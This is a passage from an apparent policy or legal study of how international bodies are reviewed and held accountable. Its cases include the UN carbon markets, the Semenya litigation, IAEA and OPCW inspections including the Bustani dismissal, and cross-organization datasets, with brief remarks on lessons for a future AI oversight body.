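The different outcomes in the two markets suggest that it is easier to establish review when a body is founded than to add it later. The CDM was already running when governments began to negotiate appeals, and they could see which countries and developers would gain or lose. Any government that preferred the existing arrangement could refuse to agree while the Board went on approving projects. Under Article 6.4, governments decided before the first project that stakeholders could bring appeals. A committee of twelve then had to write a procedure, which took about two and a half years.

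Timing probably does not explain all of the difference. Some of it may come from experience that the CDM's founders lacked. The negotiators of 2021 had seen the CDM criticized over projects such as Barro Blanco, and the officials who prepared the new procedure could draw on the failed CDM drafts.

The 2021 sentence also did not mention fees, deadlines or what a panel could order, so the Supervisory Body set the terms on which people could challenge its own decisions. The founders of a similar body, such as one that licensed AI developers, could avoid this by requiring that affected people be able to appeal without paying and have enough time to prepare. They would not need to fix every other detail in the founding text, and leaving some out would make them easier to change later. The Supervisory Body, for example, can lower its fee or extend the 14-day deadline by revising its own procedure,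 without asking every government in the climate talks to agree.

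## Caster Semenya and World Athletics: review of a private global regulator

World Athletics, which governs track and field, is a private association under the law of Monaco, whereas governments set up the Security Council, the peacekeeping mission in Haiti and the UN carbon markets. No treaty gives World Athletics power over anyone, but it decides who can run in the women's 800 meters at the Olympic Games. In 2018, when it was still called the International Association of Athletics Federations, it adopted new eligibility rules for women's races. The rules required Caster Semenya, a South African who had twice won the Olympic 800 meters, to lower her natural testosterone to keep competing in that event. She refused, and challenged the rules for seven years before arbitrators and then Swiss and European judges. She had far more access to review than the cholera victims in Haiti, but only the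 arbitrators decided whether the rules were justified, and they left some of their own doubts unresolved.

### A private regulator and its arbitrators

The founders of global administrative law were cautious about including private regulators, but a sports federation is one of the easier cases. *The ECtHR's Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland* (Hinz, 2025) describes how such bodies decide who is eligible, regulate competitions and impose sanctions. A professional runner who objects to the rules has no equivalent alternative to the Olympics.

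World Athletics depends on national federations to apply its rules, so it too relies on distributed administration, though in private hands. Kingsbury attributes the power of global sports bodies over national ones to the threat of excluding a country's teams and athletes from international events. He adds that global bodies can refuse to recognize a national federation but cannot easily rebuild it or choose its leaders. The threat can still achieve a good deal. *Yellow-carded Athletics SA walking a tight rope* (Sibembe, 2026) reports that World Athletics sent a fact-finding mission to South Africa in September 2026 and then required reforms at the national federation, including new elections in June 2027.

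Athletes have equally little choice about arbitration. To compete at the top level, they must sign contracts that send disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. The European Court of Human Rights' *Semenya v. Switzerland Q&A* (2025) explains that CAS is an arbitration body overseen by a private foundation, not a Swiss court. Sports bodies have considerable influence over the selection of arbitrators, and critics have long questioned whether CAS is independent of those bodies. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint on that point from a footballer and a speed skater, with two judges dissenting.

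Because CAS has its seat in Switzerland, the losing side can appeal to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, but only on a few narrow grounds.

### The testosterone rules

Rules that the federation adopted in 2011 barred women whose natural testosterone exceeded a set limit from women's events. In 2014 Indian sports authorities used these rules to exclude the sprinter Dutee Chand, who appealed to CAS. The CAS panel allowed her to compete while it considered her case. It found that the rules discriminated between groups of women, so the federation had to justify them. In 2015 the panel suspended the rules for two years because the federation did not have enough evidence of how much high testosterone improved these athletes' performance.

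The 2018 rules halved the testosterone limit to 5 nanomoles per liter but covered only international women's races from 400 meters to one mile, which left out Chand's sprints. They applied to certain women with differences of sex development, congenital conditions that can affect chromosomes, hormones or anatomy. These women could take medication to bring their testosterone below the limit or give up those races. The federation said the rules were necessary for fair competition. Semenya, who has been legally female since birth and had reported serious side effects from earlier treatment, said they discriminated against her and violated her dignity.

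### The arbitrators' doubts

CAS applied the most demanding standard of review in the dispute. It heard scientific evidence and asked whether the rules were a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to protect fair competition. In April 2019 it ruled against Semenya by a majority. The arbitrators accepted that the rules were discriminatory on their face, since men faced no similar restriction. But they found convincing evidence that testosterone was the main source of the physical advantages at issue, and were struck by how often athletes with Semenya's condition won medals in the restricted events.

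The panel also had serious doubts. Semenya's testosterone had varied between 0.5 and 7.85 nanomoles per liter, so an athlete might take the medication and still exceed the limit. The panel said that a rule which was "impossible or excessively difficult to apply fairly" could not be proportionate, but did not decide whether this one was. It found the evidence thin for the 1,500 meters and the mile, and suggested the federation consider waiting before applying the rules to those events. It also recognized that people could infer an athlete's medical condition if she qualified at home and then missed the international event. The panel was partly reassured that the federation could amend the rules as it learned more, and left open the possibility of examining them again.

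Two of the three arbitrators had also sat in Chand's case, where they had suspended the rules for lack of evidence. The different result is partly defensible, because the missing evidence in 2015 concerned the central claim that testosterone gave these athletes a large advantage, while the doubts in 2019 were mostly about how the rules would work. This distinction doesn't explain why the panel left the rules in force for the 1,500 meters and the mile, where it doubted the evidence of an advantage.

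### The Swiss court's narrow question

Semenya appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which temporarily suspended the rules for her in June 2019. It reversed that decision before the world championships in September, and she could not defend her 800-meter title, as reported in Swissinfo's *Semenya out of World Championships after Swiss court reverses reprieve*.

In August 2020 the court dismissed her appeal. The only available ground that fitted her complaint was that the award was "incompatible with public policy", which the court takes to mean that its result offends essential values that, in the Swiss view, should underlie any legal system. The court also had to accept the facts as CAS had found them. It doubted whether discrimination by a private body could violate public policy, and in any case considered the arbitrators' conclusion reasonable. According to Haynes (2026) in *Semenya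 v. Switzerland. Application No. 10934/21*, the court had set aside only one CAS award on public policy grounds by 2025.

The same test applies to commercial arbitration. It makes more sense there because two companies that choose arbitrators instead of judges have usually accepted that the courts will rarely interfere, whereas Semenya had to accept arbitration to do her job.

The limited review also left open the most important practical question, whether Semenya could reliably keep her testosterone below the limit. CAS had deferred that question to a possible later case, and the Swiss court upheld the award, noting that CAS might return to it.

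### The Strasbourg rulings

Semenya then sued Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights, much as Kadi had challenged European institutions because he could not sue the UN. In July 2023 a chamber of the court ruled for her by four votes to three. It considered whether Switzerland had given her sufficient institutional and procedural safeguards against discrimination, and did not judge the rules themselves. It found that the Swiss court had not properly examined the scientific basis for the rules or followed up the arbitrators' doubts. It therefore held that Switzerland had violated the ban on discrimination, taken together with the right to private life, and the right to an effective remedy.

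Switzerland had the case referred to the Grand Chamber, whose judgment of July 10, 2025, is final. By 13 votes to 4, the judges held that they could not consider the complaints about private life, discrimination and an effective remedy. Semenya did not live in Switzerland, and Switzerland had not helped write or apply the rules. Her appeal to its Supreme Court created a legal connection, but this obliged Switzerland only to give her a fair hearing there.

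The European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had not given Caster Semenya a fair hearing. *Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing* (2025), published by the European Court, sets out three conditions that entitle an athlete to a "particularly rigorous examination". A sports body must have imposed arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the dispute must concern the athlete's civil rights, and national law must treat those rights as fundamental. Semenya met all three. The Swiss court fell short mainly because it interpreted public policy very restrictively and did not pursue the doubts that CAS had raised, above all about keeping testosterone below the limit.

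The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the rules were discriminatory or violated Semenya's private life. It also did not examine the independence of CAS, because she had not raised the issue. She had not claimed damages, and the court awarded her €80,000 for legal costs.

Four judges objected that the court had avoided the main issue. Hinz agrees that the distinction between the complaints about discrimination and about an unfair hearing is hard to justify, since both arose from the same Swiss review. The criticism is strong, though the majority had reason to worry about making a country responsible for every rule challenged in its courts. Hinz also suggests that the practical loss may be small, because a court can hardly examine a discrimination case rigorously without considering whether discrimination occurred. Haynes is less hopeful and calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" because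 it left the rules intact.

Semenya could go to arbitrators and then to a supreme court with power to annul their award, but that court reviewed the award so narrowly that the power hardly mattered. An assessment that checked only whether athletics had independent review would still have rated it highly. The UN Ombudsperson for the terrorism list cannot give orders but judges each case afresh, and most petitioners have succeeded. The disputes are too different to compare success rates directly, but they suggest that the standard of review can matter as much as the reviewer's formal powers. The founders of an AI review panel would also have to choose a standard of review.

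### RFC Seraing and the courts of the European Union

Three weeks after the Grand Chamber's judgment, the EU's Court of Justice took a different route to closer review. FIFA, football's world governing body, had punished RFC Seraing, a Belgian club, for agreements with an investment fund that broke FIFA's rules on third-party ownership. Those rules restrict outside investors from buying a share in players' future transfer fees. CAS upheld most of the punishment after examining EU law in detail, according to Sportlegis (2025), and the Swiss court refused to set the award aside. The club also sued in Belgium, where the highest court asked the Court of Justice whether it had to treat the award as final.

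The Court of Justice ruled on August 1, 2025, that national law cannot make a CAS award final if the dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU and no court in a member state has checked the award against EU public policy, as Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and "Effective Judicial Review" in (Sports) Arbitration* explains. National courts must be able to make an in-depth legal check, on their own initiative if necessary, according to Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals*. Review by Swiss courts does not meet this requirement because Switzerland is not an EU member.

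The EU ruling still allows compulsory arbitration. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* notes that the judges accepted the uniform settlement of disputes as a legitimate aim. Uniformity matters in sport because rivals in the same race need the same rules. The Strasbourg judgment fits this aim well, since it requires closer review by one Swiss court. The EU ruling involves the courts of 27 countries, which could reach different conclusions, although the Court of Justice can settle disagreements about EU law. It is also narrower in subject, since a runner in Semenya's position could use it only if she could connect her exclusion with professional sport in the EU and with a basic rule of EU law.

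### How the federation made its rules

Kingsbury, writing before the Swiss court's final decision, calls the Chand and Semenya arbitrations "classic administrative law". One body made a rule, and another examined the evidence for it, the discrimination it caused and whether it was proportionate. The federation revised its rules after Chand's case, and CAS then reviewed the new version, a sequence Kingsbury compares to a dialogue. Both athletes took part in person, and other elite women found ways to make their views known. He thinks the 2018 rules could hardly have gained any legitimacy without this process.

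He is puzzled that CAS paid so little attention to how the federation had written the rules. The federation did not seem to have published a draft for comment, and CAS did not tell it what procedure to follow next time. By contrast, the WTO's Appellate Body has commented on how international bodies should set standards, in a dispute over sardine labeling.

CAS closely examined the content of the rules and mostly ignored how the federation had made them, whereas global administrative law usually emphasizes procedure. A requirement to consult affected athletes and answer their objections might have exposed the problem of fluctuating testosterone before the rules took effect, when the federation could have changed them more easily.

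### After the rulings

The Swiss court has so far interpreted the Semenya judgment narrowly. In December 2025 it rejected an appeal by a Norwegian footballer who had left a Russian club during the war in Ukraine. CAS had ordered him and his new club to pay more than €3 million. According to Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_226/2025* (2026), the court kept its restrictive test and said the Strasbourg reasoning on forced arbitration did not apply to ordinary contract disputes between players and clubs. That is a plausible reading of the Grand Chamber's conditions. A challenge to another federation's eligibility rules would better test whether the court has changed its approach.

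In January 2026 the court set aside an arbitral award that had led to the American gymnast Jordan Chiles losing an Olympic bronze medal. It acted on new evidence, not on a closer review of the arbitrators' reasoning. Her law firm, Homburger, says this was only the sixth time since 1989 that the court had reopened an award in this way.

Regulators also use the system against athletes. An American tribunal accepted that contaminated oxtail had caused the sprinter Erriyon Knighton's positive drug test and did not ban him. The World Anti-Doping Agency and World Athletics appealed to CAS, which imposed a four-year ban. In December 2026, the agency announced that the Swiss court had dismissed his appeal, according to Xinhua's *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (2026).

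In September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Добро обжаловать* (2026), reported complaints against Switzerland in Strasbourg by five other athletes, all Russians banned for doping, including the figure skater Kamila Valieva. Valieva argues that CAS and the Swiss court did not properly consider her protected status as an athlete under 16 and ignored important evidence. These cases may show how far the duty of rigorous examination extends beyond eligibility rules.

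The judgment changed little for Semenya. It was a ruling against Switzerland, so it did not annul the arbitrators' award or oblige World Athletics to change anything. The federation had already extended the rules to all women's track and field events in 2023, according to BBC's *Semenya's right to a fair hearing violated*. Semenya could have taken her case back to the Swiss court, but her lawyer said in October 2025 that she would not, according to Medicine Hat News' *Olympic champion runner Semenya ends landmark legal fight against sex eligibility rules* (2025). Days later she told Crane (2025), in *Olympic champion Caster Semenya*, "We are forever fighting." She was 34 by then and had missed two Olympic Games in her best event while the case went on.

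## Weapons inspectorates: secrecy, inspection and the removal of a director

World Athletics could have published its draft testosterone rules for comment with little risk. Openness is riskier for weapons inspectors, who need to see military sites and commercial secrets. Governments admit them more readily if they trust them to keep most of their findings confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, verifies that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. Both are common models in calls for an "IAEA for AI". Both have detailed rules to protect the governments they inspect, but those rules did not stop the OPCW's members from dismissing its director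 in 2002 for reasons a tribunal later called "extremely vague".

### How the two agencies inspect

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's agreement, set out in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), is largely a system of accounting. Iran keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors check the records against their own measurements and use containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, to detect tampering between visits. The agency needs Iran's consent to appoint inspectors. If Iran refuses so often that inspections suffer, the agency's director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments.

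The IAEA can also ask for a "special inspection" when routine visits leave doubts. Romania requested one itself after a change of government, because its new leaders suspected the old regime of hiding work on plutonium. North Korea refused one in 1993, and three decades later the agency had not requested another, according to *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023).

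OPCW members declare their relevant stocks and chemical plants, and inspectors visit those sites to check the declarations. The organization also investigates alleged chemical attacks. The OPCW sends samples to outside laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in its network, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

Its most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection, which one member can demand at a suspicious site in another, declared or not. The inspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the main protection against abuse is that the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31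 votes. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, much as a recommendation by the UN Ombudsperson takes effect unless governments act against it.

No government appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection. Governments may hold back because they might have to reveal intelligence and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The elaborate protections for the accused government therefore remain untested. Fisher and Mayhew warn that neglect can weaken a procedure, because the first government to use it will seem to be making a hostile gesture.

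### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Inspectors at both agencies report what they find, and governments decide whether a state has broken the rules. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any violation it finds, and reports the violation to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance to the state. At the OPCW, the Executive Council considers doubts about compliance and can ask a government to correct the problem. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, can then suspend some of that government's rights.

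The two agencies count votes differently. The OPCW's two main bodies also use different methods from each other (Stanič 2004).

| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a challenge inspection | OPCW Executive Council, 41 members | Three-quarters of all members (31) |
| Other matters of substance | OPCW Executive Council | Two-thirds of all members (28) |
| Matters of substance | OPCW Conference, all member states | Two-thirds of those present and voting |
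| Finding a state in non-compliance | IAEA Board of Governors, 35 members | Simple majority of those present and voting |

An abstention counts against a proposal in the OPCW's Council but has no effect in its Conference or on the IAEA's Board.

The IAEA's Statute does not define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew think this may be useful, because cases differ so much. By 2022 the IAEA's Board of Governors had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. These cases ranged from Romania, which had come forward voluntarily, to Iraq, which had run a secret weapons program. The Board did not report some other states that broke their agreements, apparently because they cooperated quickly or because Board members were not very worried. These distinctions may be sensible, but without a definition it is hard for a state to show that the Board has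 treated it more harshly than others.

### Protecting the secrets of the inspected

A government that admits OPCW inspectors can use managed access to limit what they see. It may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers or let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random. But it must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

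The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, sets further rules. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need and may not record unrelated things they notice. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the treaty's duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. A government gets 30 days' notice before a new employee receives access to confidential information about it.

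Any government can make its information confidential by designating it so. The OPCW may publish general information about its work if its members agree, but it normally needs a government's consent to release anything more specific about that government.

If a government alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution or suit. Disputes between a member state and the OPCW go to the Confidentiality Commission. Its first twenty members, whom the Conference had elected for two years, met in September 1997, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). The annex provides that the organization "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff. A chemical company that lost a valuable formula through an inspector's leak would therefore have no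 claim against the OPCW and could not take the case to the Commission, so it would have to persuade its government to complain.

### The finding against Iran

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Under the voting rule of the OPCW's Executive Council, a board of 35 would have needed 24 votes.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the Board's reasons. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The director general, Rafael Grossi, had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Board said that since 2019 Iran had obstructed the agency's work, cleaned up locations and given explanations that were not technically credible. It found that these failures broke the safeguards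 agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The Board told Iran what it had to do to close the matter, such as revealing where the missing material or contaminated equipment was. It also published its resolution and Grossi's reports, which was unusually open for an inspectorate. This is hard to reconcile with Iran's safeguards agreement, which lets the agency publish summarized information about Iran's nuclear material only if Iran agrees. The resolution does not mention any such consent.

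Iran had several ways to answer. The agreement entitles it to "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board before the Board reports Iran to the Security Council, and to take part in the Board's discussion of any question Iran raises about the agreement. Iran sent a detailed reply to Grossi's main report of May 31, which the IAEA circulated to all members on June 3 as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, addressed the Board on the day of the vote (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*, 2025).

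Two of Iran's objections were about procedure. It complained that the report relied on documents and photographs from Israel, which it regarded as an enemy and a forger. It also said that several claims were new, including one about uranium metal, and that the agency had never discussed them with Iran before the report. If that is true, the agency should have asked first, because 12 days is not long to investigate events of the late 1990s. But the Board relied mainly on Iran's lack of cooperation over six years, and Iran had long known about most of the questions involved. The objection about evidence is harder to assess, because no independent person had a role like that of the ombudsperson who can read some classified files in UN terrorism cases.

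Iran had almost no legal recourse. Its safeguards agreement provides for binding arbitration by three people, one appointed by each side and a chair chosen by those two. But it excludes disputes over a finding that the agency cannot verify non-diversion, and over anything the Board does because of that finding. Iran might have argued that the exclusion did not cover the Board's other finding, about Iran's failure to cooperate, but the Board had tied the two findings closely together. Fisher and Mayhew also report that nobody had ever used the arbitration clause in any safeguards agreement.

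The International Court of Justice was not much more accessible. The IAEA's Statute refers disputes about its meaning to the court, but only states can be parties to cases there, so Iran could not sue the agency. The Board or the agency's General Conference could ask for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorized it. Dipublico's *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* had argued that only the court or an arbitral tribunal could authoritatively settle the kind of question raised by an earlier finding against Iran in 2005. On that view, the Board's findings are political judgments on a legal question that has never been authoritatively settled for Iran.

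Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States later joined the attacks. Talk of an Israeli attack had begun before the Board met, so the timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack. Iran then refused inspectors access to the bombed sites. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to repeat its demands in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026).

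On September 9, 2026, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, one short of the OPCW Council's threshold. The meeting was closed, and reporters learned the count from unnamed diplomats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association considers action by the Security Council unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any sanctions.

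Najafi told the Board that airstrikes had made safe access "materially impossible". This defense does not excuse Iran's conduct before the strikes, but it is a serious answer to the later complaints about access. Fisher and Mayhew had pointed out that the agency could hardly verify anything in an active war zone, and that this alone should not count as non-compliance. An arbitrator could have considered whether Iran was unable to admit inspectors or was using the war as an excuse. Instead, the decision fell to a Board that included the United States, which had bombed the sites and was a sponsor of the resolution.

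### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. In 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term running until May 2005. On February 28, 2002, the American representative asked him to resign. The United States accused him of managing finances poorly, being secretive and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, and inspections there might have weakened the case for war.

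When Bustani refused to go, the United States asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him. The motion needed 28 votes and failed on March 21, with 17 members in favor, 5 opposed and 18 abstaining. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where abstentions would not count. On April 22 the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the delegations present had voted to remove him. If abstentions had counted, a two-thirds majority would have required 66 votes.

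Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. He said the Conference had given in to an American threat to withhold funding if he stayed. He asked for his lost pay and a million euros in damages, and planned to give the damages to the OPCW's technical assistance program for developing countries.

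The OPCW argued that the ILO Administrative Tribunal had no jurisdiction because a director-general was not a "staff member" and the dismissal was a political decision by the organisation's highest body, the Conference. It added that staff had to go through an internal appeals council first. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the tribunal rejected each argument. It held that the director-general was an international civil servant like his staff, and that ending his contract early was an administrative decision, whatever the politics behind it. The tribunal could review that decision even though the Conference had made it. It also thought it absurd to expect him to appeal to a council set up under his own authority and wait for a ruling from his successor.

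On the merits, the tribunal accepted that the special session was properly convened. But the Conference had given only one real reason for its decision, a lack of confidence in Bustani. The tribunal held that letting member states dismiss the head of an organization whenever they liked would expose officials to "pressures and to political change", which a fixed term exists partly to prevent. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after the accused had a chance to defend himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had received "no procedural guarantee".

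In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less any severance pay, plus €50,000 for the personal injury and €5,000 in costs.

The judgment established that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful, which matters to anyone in a similar post. It could not undo the OPCW's loss of independence during the fifteen months before the ruling. Bustani did not ask for reinstatement, and a successor had been in office for about a year. The OPCW owed the compensation, so all its members bore the cost, including the governments that had voted against removing him. The tribunal had no power over the United States, and its ruling would not stop a large contributor from threatening to withhold money again.

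The tribunal also had jurisdiction only because the OPCW had accepted it for staff disputes, and the terms of that acceptance did not clearly cover the director-general. UNESCO avoided this uncertainty in 1999 by writing the tribunal's jurisdiction into its director-general's contract.

*Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that the head of an organization is more than an employee. Member states have a legitimate interest in removing a director who has done nothing seriously wrong but runs the organization badly, and the tribunal left them little room to do so before the term ends. The founders of a new agency could list the grounds for removal, require a hearing before independent people and count abstentions as votes against removal. The IAEA's founders did none of this. Its Statute gives the director general a four-year term and forbids governments to try to influence the staff,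 but it also puts the director general under the Board's control and does not say when the Board may dismiss the director general.

### How much openness an inspectorate can bear

The main argument for secrecy is that inspections depend on access. The OPCW calls its confidentiality policy essential because its inspections are so intrusive. A government that expects leaks will declare less and dispute more of what inspectors ask to see, so an inspectorate that published everything might soon learn little. Some details could also help other people build weapons, and future violators would learn what to avoid from a full account of how inspectors caught an earlier one.

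Secrecy also makes mistakes and favoritism harder to discover. There are strong reasons to keep a plant's layout or an informant's identity secret, but they do not justify private voting by the IAEA's Board, since knowing how each government voted would not help anyone hide uranium.

The agencies have found some ways to check sensitive material without spreading it. Iran can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive design information inside Iran and leave it there. The OPCW can keep photographs and plans locked at the plant they describe. It also routinely gives members one another's declarations, so governments can check each other even when the public cannot. It uses outside laboratories, so a finding does not depend only on its own chemists. These arrangements make it harder for one careless or biased official to decide a case, though they do not let an outsider judge whether the inspectors were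 right.

Some of the four duties are therefore harder for an inspectorate than others. It can give reasons, as the IAEA did in 2025, even if it withholds part of the evidence. It cannot hold a hearing before a surprise inspection, for the same reason that the Security Council cannot warn people before freezing their money. Before it declares a violation, however, it can hold a hearing and should put each allegation to the government.

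Review causes the most trouble. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement, they debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion, but decided against it because they did not want to weaken the Board's powers. If arbitration were allowed, a state could use a long case to gain time while it built a bomb. Fisher and Mayhew add that losing a case could damage the agency's credibility.

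Delay is a real danger, but Iran's agreement already addresses it by letting the Board demand urgent action from Iran during an arbitration. The same rule could apply to challenges against the Board's findings, so that inspectors kept working while the arbitrators deliberated. The arbitrators would need clearance to see secret evidence. They could leave technical judgments to the agency and check only whether the state had a fair chance to answer and whether the evidence could support the finding. If the agency is confident of its work, this review poses less risk to it than the accusation that its findings are political.

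Even that reform would help only governments. Both agencies owe their duties of confidentiality and consultation mainly to states, although the information often belongs to the private company whose plant they inspect. The company has to rely on national law. Australia's chemical weapons statute (Australian Government, 2014), for example, contains rules on warrants, managed access, and agreements about how inspectors will work at particular facilities. These rules govern what happens at the plant, but they do not give the company standing at the OPCW in The Hague, where it could not contest an inspector's report or claim compensation for a leak. Bustani, by contrast, could go to a tribunal because he was the organization's employee.

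## What studies of many organizations have found

Disputes such as Kadi's, Semenya's and Bustani's attract lawyers because they are unusual, so they cannot show how common the four duties are, who uses them or what effect they usually have. Political scientists have studied these questions using data on many organizations. They have found that outsiders' access to international bodies has grown a great deal since 1990, though very unevenly, and that businesses dominate the comments on proposed financial rules. The best evidence on effects comes from foreign aid, where access-to-information policies were associated with better projects only when people could appeal a refusal to someone independent.

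### How far access and accountability have spread

*Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) covers 50 organizations, spread across subjects and world regions, that were randomly sampled from a list of 182. It records what formal access 298 bodies within these organizations, such as councils, committees and secretariats, gave to private actors between 1950 and 2010. Private actors here include campaign groups, companies and foundations.

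The researchers first rated each form of access for depth, from 1 (watching a meeting) to 4 (voting or lodging a legal complaint), and for range, from 1 (a few named groups) to 4 (the general public). They then added the two ratings and multiplied the sum by weights that favor permanent access over occasional invitations, and access granted by treaty over access granted by officials. For example, the UN Economic and Social Council earns 5 points for letting accredited non-governmental organizations (NGOs) speak at its meetings under a standing resolution. A body's score is the average for all its forms of access.

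Scores were low until 1990 and then rose steeply. By 2010, 208 bodies gave outsiders some access and 86, including the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave none. The average score that year was only 0.8 out of a possible 12. Averaging makes some bodies look less open than they are, since a body that already lets NGOs speak lowers its score if it also starts holding briefings for them.

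Human rights bodies were the most open in 2010, and finance and security bodies were the least open. Bodies that monitor and enforce governments' commitments have given outsiders much more access than bodies that make decisions. Tallberg and his co-authors attribute this partly to what governments need, since campaign groups can report abuses that a government would hide but are less useful, and sometimes unwelcome, when governments are trading concessions. Organizations with more democratic members were also more open.

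Nearly three-quarters of the growth in access came from changes to existing bodies, and the rest from new bodies that were open from the start. In the UN carbon markets, governments failed to add appeals to a running system but succeeded with a new one. The growth in access shows that existing bodies can still be reformed, at least in that respect. But governments give up much less by letting an NGO speak at a meeting than by letting it challenge their decisions, so the figures do not show that review is equally easy to add.

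Tallberg and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that the new openness came from a spreading belief that global governance ought to include civil society. Earlier researchers had often given this explanation. Tallberg and colleagues think those researchers overestimated the belief's importance because they had mostly studied the UN, the European Union and the large economic organizations, which are not typical. Legal scholarship built on famous cases could mislead for the same reason.

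A newer dataset covers more of the requirements of global administrative law. In *Making Global Governance Accountable*, Lall scored 52 institutions for every year from 1960 to 2018 on five kinds of mechanism: access to information, evaluation of the institution's work, complaints from people it has harmed, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation by outsiders. Each kind is worth up to five points. For instance, an institution with a complaints procedure gets further points if the procedure is independent of the secretariat, protects complainants' confidentiality, forbids retaliation and checks whether remedies are carried out.

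All five average scores rose. The scores for evaluation and participation began rising in the 1970s, and the other three in the mid-1990s, after a scandal over a World Bank dam project on India's Narmada River. But the differences between institutions mostly grew too, as the three best-known economic organizations illustrate.

| | World Bank | IMF | World Trade Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Strong policy | Weak policy | Limited policy |
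| Evaluation | Independent office | Strong | None |
| Complaints from affected people | Inspection Panel | None | None |
| International NGOs active in its field | Many | A moderate number | Few |
| Difficulty for governments of monitoring its staff | High | High | Low |

Lall argues that campaigners can press for reform more effectively when there are many of them, and that governments are more willing to agree when they too have trouble finding out what an institution's staff are doing (last two rows of the table). Lall tested this by comparing each institution with itself over time. Reforms were more likely when more international NGOs worked on an institution's subject, and NGOs based in the institution's five largest member economies accounted for about half of this relationship. People harmed by an institution may therefore depend on campaigners in rich countries taking an interest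 in their problem.

Lall's sample consists of institutions that donor governments thought worth assessing, so it leaves out most small ones, which he says have largely kept their old arrangements. Grigorescu (2010), in *The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations*, studied more than 70 organizations and found that offices for overseeing staff spread partly because organizations copied one another. Squatrito and Sommerer, in *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*, collected data on 94 informal groupings of governments and concluded that no single account explains which ones admit outsiders.

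Only 13 of the 27 UN bodies in one survey had a policy on public access to information, a basic form of transparency, according to Inter Press Service's *Most UN Agencies Lack Access to Information Policies, Survey Finds* (2023). The UN Secretariat had none. The UN Industrial Development Organization had adopted a policy a year and a half earlier but had not published it. The survey also lists the World Trade Organization as having no policy, while Lall says it has a limited one, presumably because the two sources define such policies differently. Most UN agencies with a policy hear appeals internally, whereas independent panels are more common at development banks.

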